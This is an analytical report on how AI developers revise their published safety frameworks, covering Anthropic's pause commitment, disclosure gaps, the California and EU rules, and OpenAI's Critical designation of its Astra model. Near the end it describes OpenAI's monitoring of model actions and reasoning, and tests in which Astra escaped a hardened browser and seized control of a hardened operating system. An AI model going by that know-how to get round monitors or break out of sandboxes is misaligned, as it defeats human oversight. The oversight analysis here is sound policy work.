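Readers didn't necessarily learn more from a longer account. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 was about 14,000 words long, but two thirds of the changes were silent on the strict reading. Google DeepMind described its revision to version 3.1 in 358 words, and slightly less than half of its changes were silent. Accounts with more separate items tended to identify more of the changes, though eight revisions are too few to establish a pattern.

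Anthropic has also published marked-up copies showing every edit for five of its seven revisions, but not for version 3.0. Zhu traced the marked-up revision from 3.0 to 3.1 and found five material changes. The marked-up copy showed all five, while the written accounts clearly described only three. Readers of a marked-up copy still have to work out which edits matter and whether they make the policy stricter or looser.

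### What developers loosened

Excluding additions, 75 percent of the material changes across all twelve revisions weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. This figure doesn't show that developers are giving in to commercial pressure. If changes caused by learning loosened commitments half the time and changes caused by temptation did so 90 percent of the time, as in the earlier example, a 75 percent share would imply that temptation caused about five eighths of the changes. But the first frameworks may have promised more than anyone knew how to deliver, in which case learning alone could explain the 75 percent share.

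Google DeepMind's revision of its threshold for AI research made the threshold harder to check. The old version covered AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates", and the new one refers to acceleration "from historical rates". Suppose a measure of AI progress rose by 10 points a year in 2020–2024 and by 16 in 2025, and now rises by 21 a year. Under the old wording, an outsider would conclude that the rate of progress had more than doubled. Under the new wording, the company could compare 21 with 16 and find an increase of less than a third.

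Another change in the revision may matter as much. The old threshold applied to a model that "can or has been used" to accelerate AI development in this way, while the new one applies only to a model that "has been used" to do so. A developer would therefore no longer reach the threshold merely by having a model capable of such acceleration. The company announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions. Zhu classed the change as partially announced because the company did not say that this definition had become less precise.

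Anthropic's version 3.0 had 86 material changes, the most of any revision in the study. The company publicly explained the largest, the removal of its promise to pause unilaterally, and Zhu counted it as announced. But 58 of the 86 were unannounced on the strict reading, and 27 on the lenient one. For instance, Anthropic didn't mention that it had dropped a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards than its baseline. OpenAI was also selective in its 2025 changelog. It disclosed the new competitor clause, but none of the twelve items mentioned that a commitment to keep enabling outside research and government access had become discretionary.

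Zhu found nine files that developers had replaced without changing the version number. Most of the edits were trivial, such as corrected spellings, but in March 2025 Meta changed the scope of its whole framework so that it no longer covered models that only matched the most capable existing ones. Citations of "version 1.1" from before and after that change therefore refer to different promises.

Developers also disclosed their weakenings less clearly than their strengthenings. On the strict reading, 70 percent of weakenings were silent, compared with 52 percent of strengthenings. On the lenient reading, the gap nearly disappears, at about 33 and 30 percent. Developers apparently mentioned the subject of a change about as often whether they had weakened or strengthened a commitment, but were less likely to make the direction of the change clear when they had weakened it.

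Zhu considers two explanations from the sociology of organisations. In a large organisation, the people who write a changelog may not know about every change, which would make disclosure patchy but wouldn't favour good news. Organisations may also present outsiders with a more flattering picture than their conduct supports, which would favour good news. Zhu thinks the gap between 70 and 52 percent fits the second explanation better, but doesn't conclude that anyone meant to hide anything, since changelog writers may just be proud of what they have added. The lenient figures, however, fit the first explanation well.

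### How far to trust the figures

A language model made most of the initial classifications, and no human other than Zhu checked them. Zhu also wrote the rules for classifying changes and decided which classification to keep when the models disagreed. All the models were versions of Anthropic's Claude, and Anthropic's framework was among those studied. Claude models could share the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement between independent people would be, though this doesn't show that the results are biased.

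The models agreed well on whether a change was material and on its direction, but less on whether a developer had announced it. On a sample of 50 commitments, two further models matched Zhu's classifications of announcements with scores of 0.59 and 0.60, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Both scores are below 0.667, the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Most of the disagreement was over whether a change was announced or only partially announced.

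When Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, the lenient figure fell from 53 to 30 percent, while the strict figure fell only from 67 to 64 percent. The strict figure is therefore more stable, though it also depends on how finely a framework is divided into commitments. When Zhu instead counted changed sections, treating a section as announced if the developer had announced any change in it, the strict figure fell to 49 percent and the lenient figure to 20 percent.

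The gap between weakenings and strengthenings is less certain than either overall rate. It appears in seven of the eight revisions, but several of these contain very few strengthenings (two in OpenAI's and four in Anthropic's version 3.0). The statistical test of the gap also treats every change as independent, although changes in the same revision share a changelog and probably the same authors.

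Nobody has applied the same method to, say, chemical companies' safety rules or banks' risk policies, so it isn't clear whether 64 percent is unusually high.

The overall rates also cover many commitments that have little to do with halting. Developers were worst at disclosing changes to how they manage their frameworks, leaving 78 percent undisclosed on the strict reading. Changes to what follows from a test result are the closest category to a halt clause, and developers left 53 percent of these undisclosed on the strict reading and 28 percent on the lenient one. If outsiders noticed only the 47 percent of such changes that developers clearly announced, an amendment cost of 6 would fall to an expected 2.8, and about three quarters of high-risk developers in the model would publish. This estimate is probably too pessimistic for a prominent promise to halt, because journalists and researchers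 compare versions of the text themselves, but it may be about right for the definitions and exceptions that determine whether the promise ever applies.

### What the law requires when a framework changes

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". If the developer makes a "material modification", it must publish the modified framework and "a justification for that modification within 30 days" (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the law doesn't define a material modification, so the developer makes the first judgement about whether a change counts.

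The 30-day publication period may also let a developer deploy a model under a threshold that outsiders haven't seen. On a literal reading, it could amend its threshold on 1 June, deploy a model under the new terms on 2 June and publish those terms at the end of the month. The developer's separate duty to publish and comply with its framework suggests otherwise, but the law isn't explicit about which version applies until the new one is published.

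The EU's rules are more detailed. Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a developer that signs must include a version number, a date and a changelog "describing how and why the Framework has been updated" with every update to its framework. It must also assess the framework at least every twelve months once a model is on the market, or sooner if it has reason to think the framework is no longer adequate. The assessment must cover any instances in which the developer didn't follow the framework, and why. The EU's AI Office gets unredacted access to each update within five business days of the update's approval.

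The public gets much less information than the AI Office. The developer has to publish only a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The AI Office could therefore compare two full versions clause by clause while outside researchers saw two identical summaries. Customers and staff can't react to a change they never see, although the AI Office could.

Neither set of rules clearly requires a developer to list each commitment it has changed. A developer can write a good justification for revising its framework without identifying everything it revised. In March 2026, for example, Anthropic changed the risk tiers in its Frontier Compliance Framework, a separate document from the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic wrote in the changelog that it had revised the tiers in all four risk categories "to better align with our evolving threat models and capability assessments".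 Readers learned where the changes were and why Anthropic made them, but not whether any tier had become easier or harder to reach. They also couldn't check the earlier versions, which were no longer on the host site when Zhu collected the documents.

A regulator could argue that the word "how" in the EU's rule requires more than this. California also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. That prohibition might cover a developer that described a loosened threshold as a tightened one, but it is less likely to cover one that truthfully described some changes and left out others.

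The new duties haven't yet produced clearer accounts. In the three revisions completed before California's law took effect in January 2026, 60 percent of material changes counted as silent under the strict reading, compared with 67 percent in the five completed afterwards. This doesn't show that the law made disclosure worse, because there were so few revisions and the two groups included different companies. Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change and its direction, which would at least make omissions easier to identify.

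### The case for free revision

A threshold that nobody can correct may be worse than none, which is a reason not to make thresholds as hard as possible to change. Developers write them before they have seen the capabilities they cover, and a badly drawn threshold can force a halt over a harmless model. It can also miss a dangerous one, and the developer can then defend the release by saying it followed its framework.

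Stelling and colleagues, who mostly criticise the frameworks as too weak, accept that companies may have made some revisions because they learned that their original commitments were poorly calibrated. They add that a company might strengthen its internal practice while simplifying what it publishes, so a weaker text doesn't always mean weaker protection. They object that outsiders can't tell adaptation from weakening when a company doesn't explain its changes.

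A rigid threshold, like a strict rule about doubt, could discourage careful developers from publishing. Suppose a low-risk developer has a 10 percent chance of meeting its threshold because of a real danger, and a further 25 percent chance of meeting it with a harmless model because of how the threshold is worded. With R = 12 and C = 10, and no way to amend the threshold, its expected loss from publishing would be 3.5. That is more than the 3 it could gain in reputation, so it would not publish. If it could correct the false alarms without penalty but still had to halt for the real danger, its expected loss would be only 1. A developer that did publish under a rigid rule would have good reason to word its threshold so vaguely that it never needed to change it.

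Making a threshold difficult to amend may also lead a developer to conclude instead that its model hasn't reached the threshold. Outsiders would find that harder to detect than an open change to the published text, which at least shows them that the old promise no longer holds.

Regulators don't want frameworks to stay fixed either. The Code requires developers to keep theirs at least "state-of-the-art", which means revising them. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter recommended regular reviews of the Code itself, perhaps every two years, with emergency updates only in very rare cases. They wanted a regular schedule so that developers could plan ahead. A schedule for developers' own frameworks would also make revisions less suspicious, because a change made on a date fixed long in advance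 is weaker evidence that a developer was tempted to loosen its threshold than one made just before a release.

These arguments support letting a developer correct mistakes more than they support letting it loosen a threshold whenever it likes. In the false-alarm example, the low-risk developer needs an easy way to fix a badly worded threshold, but it doesn't need a way to avoid halting for a real danger. An amendment made for either purpose may look the same to outsiders, and the developer holds most of the evidence about which kind it is making. It could share some of that evidence by identifying the harmless model that the old threshold would have stopped and explaining which dangerous models the new one would still stop.

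## Anthropic's pause commitment, 2023 to 2026

In September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause if its models were becoming dangerous faster than it could safeguard them. It withdrew the promise in February 2026, before its models had reached the levels at which it expected the promise to cause trouble. That November it delayed training its next model, although none of its published thresholds required it to.

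### The first promise

The first Responsible Scaling Policy matched levels of capability with safety levels such as ASL-3. Anthropic wrote in its announcement that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures couldn't keep up. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's response to the British government's work on the subject, was more direct, describing "our commitment to pause the scaling" of its models, and/or delay their deployment, as perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy.

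Anthropic described the policy on its first page as a public commitment to a framework that would "evolve over time". Readers knew the text could change, but they had little reason to think Anthropic would remove its most notable part, the commitment to pause.

In the announcement, Anthropic also promised to write its ASL-4 safeguards, the ones for models beyond the next level, before it reached ASL-3. Until it wrote them, nobody could say what the company would have to do to end a pause at ASL-4.

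### Softer wording in version 2.0

Version 2.0 of the policy took effect in October 2024. Anthropic still described it in the opening lines as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards, but the summary of what would happen if the safeguards were late no longer mentioned a pause. If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that Anthropic couldn't implement immediately, the company would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" until they were in place.

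Anthropic could reduce interim risk by pausing, but a quick substitute for the missing safeguards might also be enough, and Anthropic would judge whether the remaining risk was acceptable. The policy still had a section headed "Restrict Deployment and Further Scaling", so stopping remained possible. GovAI read the old policy as a commitment to pause development and deployment if Anthropic couldn't implement the required safeguards before reaching the next level. That seems right for the text as a whole, although the softer wording gave the company more ways to avoid a pause.

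Version 2 also had a competitor clause. As quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, it said Anthropic "might lower its Required Safeguards" if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own models, and invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government. The words "about to pass" made the clause riskier, because Anthropic could invoke it before a rival had acted. The clause was still an exception to Anthropic's default, which was to hold back.

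Anthropic made two smaller revisions in spring 2025. In version 2.1 (March), it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below, because it had found that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". In version 2.2 (14 May), it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to withstand. It activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 later that month.

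Anthropic justified the second change by arguing that the biological threat came from large numbers of people using an unprotected model, and that this was more likely to happen through a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to bypass its safeguards, than through theft by one of the few employees capable of it. Outsiders can assess this argument, and it may well be correct. But the change came within weeks of the first model that needed the standard, as one would expect if the company were struggling to meet it. thezvi lists among the policy's failings that requirements "got changed somewhat when inconvenient".

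In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that its safeguards for ASL-4 and beyond were still "largely undefined". It was therefore unclear what Anthropic would have to do to end a pause on the models most likely to require one.

### When version 3.0 still requires a delay

In version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic separated what it would do itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. The stricter safeguards moved to the second list, and the company wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". An appendix on competitors contains what remains of the promise to halt:

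| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Must it delay? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | A strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Overall risk reduction at least as good as theirs | Yes, until it matches them |
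| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

Here, Anthropic ties "highly capable" to the threshold for automated AI research, so a model that could help a well-funded team build a new biological weapon wouldn't by itself trigger either promise of delay. Anthropic would still have to extend its existing protections to more uses.

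The appendix also doesn't cover the situation in which halting alone is hardest. Suppose Anthropic is about to finish a highly capable model while two rivals, one careful and one careless, are four months behind. Anthropic doesn't have a clear lead and can't show that all its competitors are safe, so it has no obligation to delay. If the careless rival stopped competing, the second row would apply and Anthropic would have to match the careful one.

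Uncertainty now works in Anthropic's favour. Version 2 put the burden of proof on the claim that a model was safe. Under version 3.0, Anthropic has to delay only if it has "clear" or "strong" evidence about other companies, and it expects that in many cases it won't have enough information to tell which situation it is in.

A promise like this is easier to keep, but outsiders learn less from it. In the earlier example of a developer equally likely to face a halting cost of 3 or 10, with R = 8, a high-risk developer expected to lose 3.3 by publishing an unconditional promise, so only low-risk developers published. Suppose instead that the promise applies only when the developer has a clear lead, and that halting costs 3 with a lead and 10 without one. The developer still halts when the cost is 3 and never breaks its word. But a high-risk developer now expects to lose only 0.6 × 0.5 × 3 = 0.9,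 less than the 1.5 its reputation is worth when both kinds publish. Both kinds publish, so outsiders can't use the promise to tell them apart.

### What Anthropic added

Anthropic replaced the old promise with a Frontier Safety Roadmap, regular risk reports and outside reviews of some of the reports. The roadmap contains goals for security, alignment (making models behave as intended), safeguards and policy. These goals are "not hard commitments", but Anthropic says it will grade its progress in public and will try not to weaken a goal merely because it can't reach it. One of the first goals was to launch ambitious research projects on security. In April, Anthropic reported that it had done so and had replaced the goal with more detailed ones.

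Outsiders could learn more from the risk reports than from a threshold. In them, Anthropic has to explain whether it thinks the benefits of its models justify their risks, and acknowledge when it considers a model significantly dangerous in absolute terms, even if rivals' models are just as dangerous. If it relies on that comparison to justify proceeding when industry-wide risk is high, it must also describe how its safeguards compare with its competitors' and what it has done to encourage regulation. A government could learn from such a report that a dangerous capability is close, which it can't learn from a published threshold.

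Outside reviewers can publish their disagreements with a report, including concerns about how Anthropic has treated them. Neither they nor their organisation may have a financial interest in the company. However, Anthropic wrote in February that its models did not yet require outside review, though it was running pilots.

None of these additions requires Anthropic to stop where the old policy would have required it. They replace some of Anthropic's promises about how it will act with promises to disclose information, and outsiders must rely largely on Anthropic for that information until reviewers see the full reports.

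### The company's reasons

Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. The first was that the thresholds had proved much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biological tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high. It had supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time such studies finished. The second reason was that governments had moved slowly and had come to care more about competitiveness than safety. The third was that some of the higher safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cited a report in which the research organisation RAND said that security against the most capable states' top-priority operations is "currently not possible" and will probably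 need help from the national security community.

Ambiguous tests are a reason to change the condition that triggers a pause, but not to weaken the commitment to pause once it is met. The third reason does explain the weaker commitment. If the safeguards can't be built, a promise to wait for them is a promise to stop indefinitely, and if rivals carry on, the least careful of them determines how fast the field moves. Anthropic could have kept the promise in name by defining ASL-4 so that it was easy to meet. It rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy, which is to its credit, because outsiders would have found a lenient definition much harder to notice than a change to the promise itself.

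The reasons also suggest how the company privately viewed the risk. If a developer says the safeguards may be impossible to build alone, it implies that p, its chance of meeting the trigger before the safeguards are ready, is high, unless it thinks the capability is very far away. Anthropic evidently didn't think the capability was that distant. It wrote in the new policy that a case where one company paused while careless rivals carried on had not yet arisen, but looked "likely enough that we want to prepare for it".

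Withdrawing a promise early can be a warning even without such a statement. Let R = 8, C = 10 and h = 0. Suppose a developer loses 2 in trust if it withdraws its promise now, but would lose 7 if it waited until a model met the trigger, when everyone could see why. A high-risk developer expects to lose 0.6 × 7 = 4.2 by waiting, so it withdraws now, while a low-risk developer expects to lose only 0.1 × 7 = 0.7 and keeps its promise. Publishing a threshold suggests a low p, so abandoning one suggests a high p. The inference isn't certain, because Anthropic may also have lost hope that governments or rivals would join a halt, which would make halting alone seem less useful without raising p.

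### What people thought they had been promised

thezvi thanks Anthropic for announcing the change in advance and still concludes that it broke promises on which people had relied. He argues that this makes it harder to trust Anthropic in future, and harder for AI companies and governments to coordinate. He doesn't think the company should have kept to the old text simply because it had promised to, even where pausing made no sense. His complaint is that a good reason for breaking a promise doesn't cancel the price of breaking it.

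Some of Anthropic's own statements support the claim about reliance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many of the thousands of people the company had recruited joined because it was known for some responsible practice. He said he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice it was, but he doesn't say how many of them had the pause in mind. Anthropic also credits the policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks within months. So the company received much of the promise's potential benefit years before the promise might have required any sacrifice, which is the pattern Kydland and Prescott described with patents.

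Karnofsky, who helped develop if-then commitments before he joined Anthropic, advocated the rewrite. According to thezvi, he thinks the earlier strategy of specific commitments was a mistake and aspirational goals are better. He also sees the change as a natural extension of the policy being a living document. But thezvi thinks that description is misleading, because Anthropic used to treat dangerous competitors as an emergency that might force it to relax the policy, and now says it may cross the thresholds first unless others hold back too.

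Karnofsky's 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment can support either side of the argument over whether Anthropic promised to pause even if other companies didn't. He presented voluntary commitments partly as a step towards regulation and allowed for escape clauses, so a careful reader shouldn't have expected Anthropic to stop alone in all circumstances. But companies wouldn't have needed escape clauses if they had promised to delay only when everyone else did.

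Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, takes a position between the two. In remarks that thezvi quotes, he calls the old policy "obviously unworkable" given what Anthropic is trying to do. He thinks the company was right to abandon it, but that people should hold the company accountable for breaking its promises. Habryka would like Anthropic to stop scaling and campaign for a general pause, but he doesn't want the policy to be its reason. He says a company that stopped for that reason would look as if it had accidentally sabotaged itself and now wanted to hold back everyone else.

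His position fits fairly well with Lohmann's result about central bankers, that the public does best when breaking a commitment is possible but carries a heavy penalty. If critics forgave developers for breaking any promise that turned out to be unwise, A would be close to zero for any developer with a plausible explanation. If critics never forgave this, developers would either publish no commitments or keep to bad rules.

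### Commitments or statements of intent

The texts from 2023 to 2025 were commitments in the ordinary sense. Anthropic repeatedly used the word "commitment", both in the policy and elsewhere, and said what it would do if its safeguards fell behind. But it also kept the power to amend the texts, so no one should have counted on the terms staying the same.

If the texts were instead statements of intent, Anthropic broke no commitment in February 2026. But then they did not bind the company, and outsiders should have given it no credit for them in 2023. Anthropic can't easily claim the reputation it gained from making a commitment while also saying it never made one.

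On the commitment reading, what outsiders could have learned depends on A. Anthropic certainly lost some trust. thezvi writes that almost all mainstream coverage presented the change as a retreat from the company's core safety promises, and that some observers now consider such commitments worthless. Nine months later, though, Anthropic raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, according to Ortutay (2026), *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. It might have raised more, or kept more of its staff, if it hadn't changed the policy, but the amendment plainly didn't keep investors away. If developers could have foreseen this in 2023, a promise to pause was not much of a costly signal, however sincerely they meant it.

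thezvi says of version 3.0 that "there are no commitments, only statements of intent". This goes slightly too far. Anthropic still writes that it "will delay" in two situations, and it has to publish risk reports on a schedule, so an outsider could catch it in a breach. For a developer in a close race with a careless rival, however, his description is accurate.

### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by July 2026. The board approves changes in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic must publish each new version no later than the day it takes effect, so it doesn't have to give advance notice.

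Some readers of version 3.0 apparently wondered whether Anthropic could still pause in situations that the appendix didn't cover. In version 3.1, published in April, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. By version 3.4, it stated that it "would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" in other cases too. This statement isn't binding, and Anthropic could have made it without meaning it, though it may still describe what the leadership believes.

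Version 3.2 gave the Trust more power over outside reviews. In version 3.3, Anthropic rewrote its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons to "better track the threat model of concern". The old threshold covered models that could "significantly help" groups such as moderately resourced teams with expert support to cause catastrophes far worse than COVID-19. The new one covers models that could replace a world-leading specialist, one of perhaps a few hundred, whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. But the weapons now need only be capable of harm comparable to COVID-19. The first change probably makes the threshold harder to reach and the second makes it easier. Anthropic explained the rewrite only briefly and didn't say which change matters more.

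In the July revision, version 3.4, Anthropic decided not to count the AI research threshold as crossed if AI tools were only keeping progress from slowing down. Suppose models used to improve ninefold a year, but would now improve only threefold without help from AI because other sources of progress were running out. If AI tools keep the rate at ninefold, they have doubled the pace of progress, since two years at the slower rate would also give 3 × 3 = 9. Outsiders would see no acceleration, however, and the threshold would not be met under version 3.4.

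Anthropic reasons that such a trend might simply continue, whereas the threshold is meant to detect the start of a runaway process in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves. This reasoning is sound, but it would leave the company with no duty to delay even when AI was contributing half of all progress. The revision took effect in the same month that Anthropic found Claude Opus 5 had not crossed the threshold. There is no sign that the old wording would have led to a different finding, and the company explained the change in some detail.

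Version 3.4 also reduced the number of employees entitled to see unredacted risk reports. Previously, all staff with regular clearance could read them. Now Anthropic has to show them to at least 200 people, and everyone else with regular clearance gets a minimally redacted version. Anthropic said that some information is too sensitive to circulate in a fast-growing company. This is plausible, but employees are among the few people who could recognise a misleading public report, so the change slightly lowers the chance that anyone would expose one.

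### The delay of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model by at least six weeks. News reports disagreed about what it had delayed. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) described a delay to training, although its headline also referred to the release.

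According to Rojas (2026), *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, which quotes the essay, Anthropic moved the start of pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model, from November to January. Current models stayed on sale. The delay will presumably push back the next model's release, but the company wasn't withholding a finished product.

Amodei said the purpose was to "improve the security guarding its model weights and the quality of its alignment". Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports him as saying that neither an incident nor a credible concern that one had occurred prompted the decision. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. It had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal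 systems, a number Amodei considered typical of what AI tools were finding across the industry.

No published threshold required the delay. Anthropic had found in September that its models didn't meet the test for accelerating AI research, and its remaining promises to delay apply only to a highly capable model that it has built or is about to build. The decision does fit Anthropic's statement about strongly considering a pause in other cases.

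Anthropic had also delayed a release earlier, before it had a scaling policy and without having promised to. Amodei said at a Council on Foreign Relations event that the company had held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months because it wasn't sure how safe the technology was.

### What an unpromised halt shows

A developer that halts after promising to may do so only to avoid the breach cost. With R = 8 and C = 5, even a developer with h = 0 would halt, so outsiders learn nothing about how much it cares about the harm. A developer that made no promise faces no breach cost, so if it halts when C = 5, its concern about the harm and its gain in reputation must together be worth at least 5. Outsiders who think the gain in reputation is worth 3 can infer that h is at least 2.

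The gain in reputation may have been large in November. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers had broken with Anthropic in the preceding months, that more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and that a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had just declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Anthropic therefore had good reason to show restraint even if its leaders' concern about the risk hadn't changed.

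Outsiders also learn little about danger from a halt the developer hadn't promised. When a developer halts at a published threshold, they learn that one of its models has a particular capability. In November they learned that Anthropic wanted a higher standard of safety, but not what finding, if any, had made the old one seem too low. Nolan mentions rumours that weekend of a breakthrough in defeating encryption, which Anthropic hadn't confirmed and some experts doubted. If Anthropic had published a threshold for such a capability and had a duty to report on it, people would have had less need to guess.

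No one can plan around a decision that the company might not repeat. After Anthropic announced some temporary changes of pace earlier in the year, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that the world needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". The same objection applies to the November delay. Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it couldn't build AI safely. This is a kind of if-then commitment, but the condition is what the company's leaders believe, which outsiders can't observe.

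### Whether the delay was cheap

Amodei argued that six weeks was substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. If the gap is three months, a six-week delay uses up nearly half of it. He said Chinese developers are generally six to twelve months behind, in which case the delay uses up between an eighth and a quarter of that gap. But this assumes that rivals kept working at full speed, and OpenAI was also pausing some training and holding back models that month. Postponing a training run is also probably easier than shelving a finished model, because no customers are waiting for it and the company can use the computers for something else. Outsiders have to take Anthropic's word that the run would otherwise have started in November.

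Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement. If the delay itself made the company more valuable, then C was negative and even a developer that cared nothing about the harm would have delayed, so the delay would provide no evidence about h.

The rise doesn't establish that, because a share price responds to the difference between the news and what investors expected. Suppose the company would be worth 100 with no delay, 97 with a six-week delay and 81 with a long halt. Investors who thought no delay and a long halt equally likely would value it at 90.5. If they then learned that the delay was six weeks, they would raise their valuation to 97, a gain of about 7 percent, even though the company was worth 3 percent less than it would have been with no delay. Investors may also have reacted to other parts of the essay, or to the rumours about encryption.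 The shares had also been trading for only eleven days, so a large move at the open isn't very surprising.

The share price is better evidence that the delay did Anthropic little harm than that it helped the company. Investors are unlikely to have bid up the shares if they believed that six weeks would lose Anthropic its place among the leading developers. The company told Fortune that it might extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January. Anthropic would give up more by extending it, especially if OpenAI had resumed by then, and outsiders could infer more from that decision about how much the company is willing to sacrifice.

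## OpenAI's Critical threshold and the Astra model

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its Astra model met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the level at which it had promised in its Preparedness Framework to halt further development. By then OpenAI had slowed parts of the work on Astra for several weeks, restarted its largest training run and decided that Astra was safe enough to release. This is among the most direct tests of a halt clause that outsiders have had, but it is still hard to say whether the clause changed what OpenAI did.

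### From suspicion to release

After a few days of tests in early August, OpenAI saw that Astra had become much better at writing software and at attacking it. On the night of 6 August it concluded that it couldn't rule out Critical capability, and it announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It also told the White House that it planned to delay Astra's release, according to Axios's *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

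Much of what followed was about reinforcement learning (RL), a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and software rewards good results.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | How this compares with the clause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 August | Paused Astra work that didn't meet new security requirements | It acted before finding that Astra was Critical, but let other Astra work continue |
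| 18 August | Reported a two-week pause in RL training on its latest models meant for deployment, and kept its largest planned RL run on hold | Some development stopped, while smaller training runs continued |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run | Development resumed before any formal finding |
| 1 September | Designated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release | The finding came with a reason to carry on |
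| 3 September | Began the rollout, with the most advanced cyber capabilities limited to a small group of testers | Release depended on the safeguards |

OpenAI doesn't seem to have used its discretion to avoid finding that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. The threshold refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", but the examples OpenAI published were narrower. Astra built working attacks on recent flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from web pages, and used two previously unknown flaws in the process. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI could have argued that these weren't "many" systems, but it had less reason to by 1 September because it considered its safeguards ready. Potential customers could also see from the designation how capable the model was.

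### Whether development halted

OpenAI kept developing Astra in August. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, it wrote that some Astra training and evaluation already met its new requirements, while many other workloads remained paused. On 28 August, four days before it designated Astra Critical, OpenAI restarted a training run that was apparently meant for future versions of Astra.

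Anyone who reads "halt further development" literally could fairly call this a breach, because the clause has no exception for work done under tight security. Axios reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required, but the framework uses the word "halt".

OpenAI's best defence is that the clause hadn't taken effect. It applies to a model that reaches Critical, and OpenAI made that finding only on 1 September. If OpenAI only forecasts that a model will reach Critical, its policy requires additional safeguards during development and doesn't mention a halt. OpenAI did roughly this in August. The halt would also have lasted only until OpenAI specified suitable safeguards, and it had specified at least some of them by 18 August. OpenAI went further than the clause requires in one respect, by keeping workloads paused until they met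 the new requirements rather than only until it had written them.

The wording probably supports this defence, but the defence also means that the clause never stopped anything. OpenAI announced that Astra was Critical in the same post in which it called the safeguards sufficient, so it never publicly regarded Astra as both Critical and inadequately protected. Any developer that controls the date of the finding can finish its safeguards first. The public loses little if the developer takes precautions from the first suspicion, as OpenAI did. If a developer kept training at full speed while it completed its assessment, only the vaguer requirement for additional safeguards would restrain it.

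OpenAI's judgement on 1 September also concerned release, whereas its framework requires sufficient safeguards during development too. OpenAI described its development safeguards in some detail, but didn't state as explicitly that they were sufficient.

### Whether outsiders could read the standard

In April 2025, OpenAI had no published standard for Critical safeguards. It published part of one in posts in August and September 2026. For research, OpenAI required stronger isolation of any system running model-written code, and network controls meant to prevent a single break-in from opening a route to the internet. It also required monitoring of the models' actions and reasoning. If the monitoring system flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. Otherwise, they are expected to pause the activity.

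OpenAI wrote that releasing Astra requires safeguards that robustly prevent attackers from using the model to exploit unknown flaws in hardened critical systems. The safeguards must also quickly detect and contain harmful actions that the model takes on its own.

Outsiders can tell from this what kinds of protection OpenAI wanted, but not how much it considered enough. Under its framework, OpenAI sets an "efficacy threshold" for each safeguard, the level of performance it must reach. In September, OpenAI published test results without these thresholds. Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in tests designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model.

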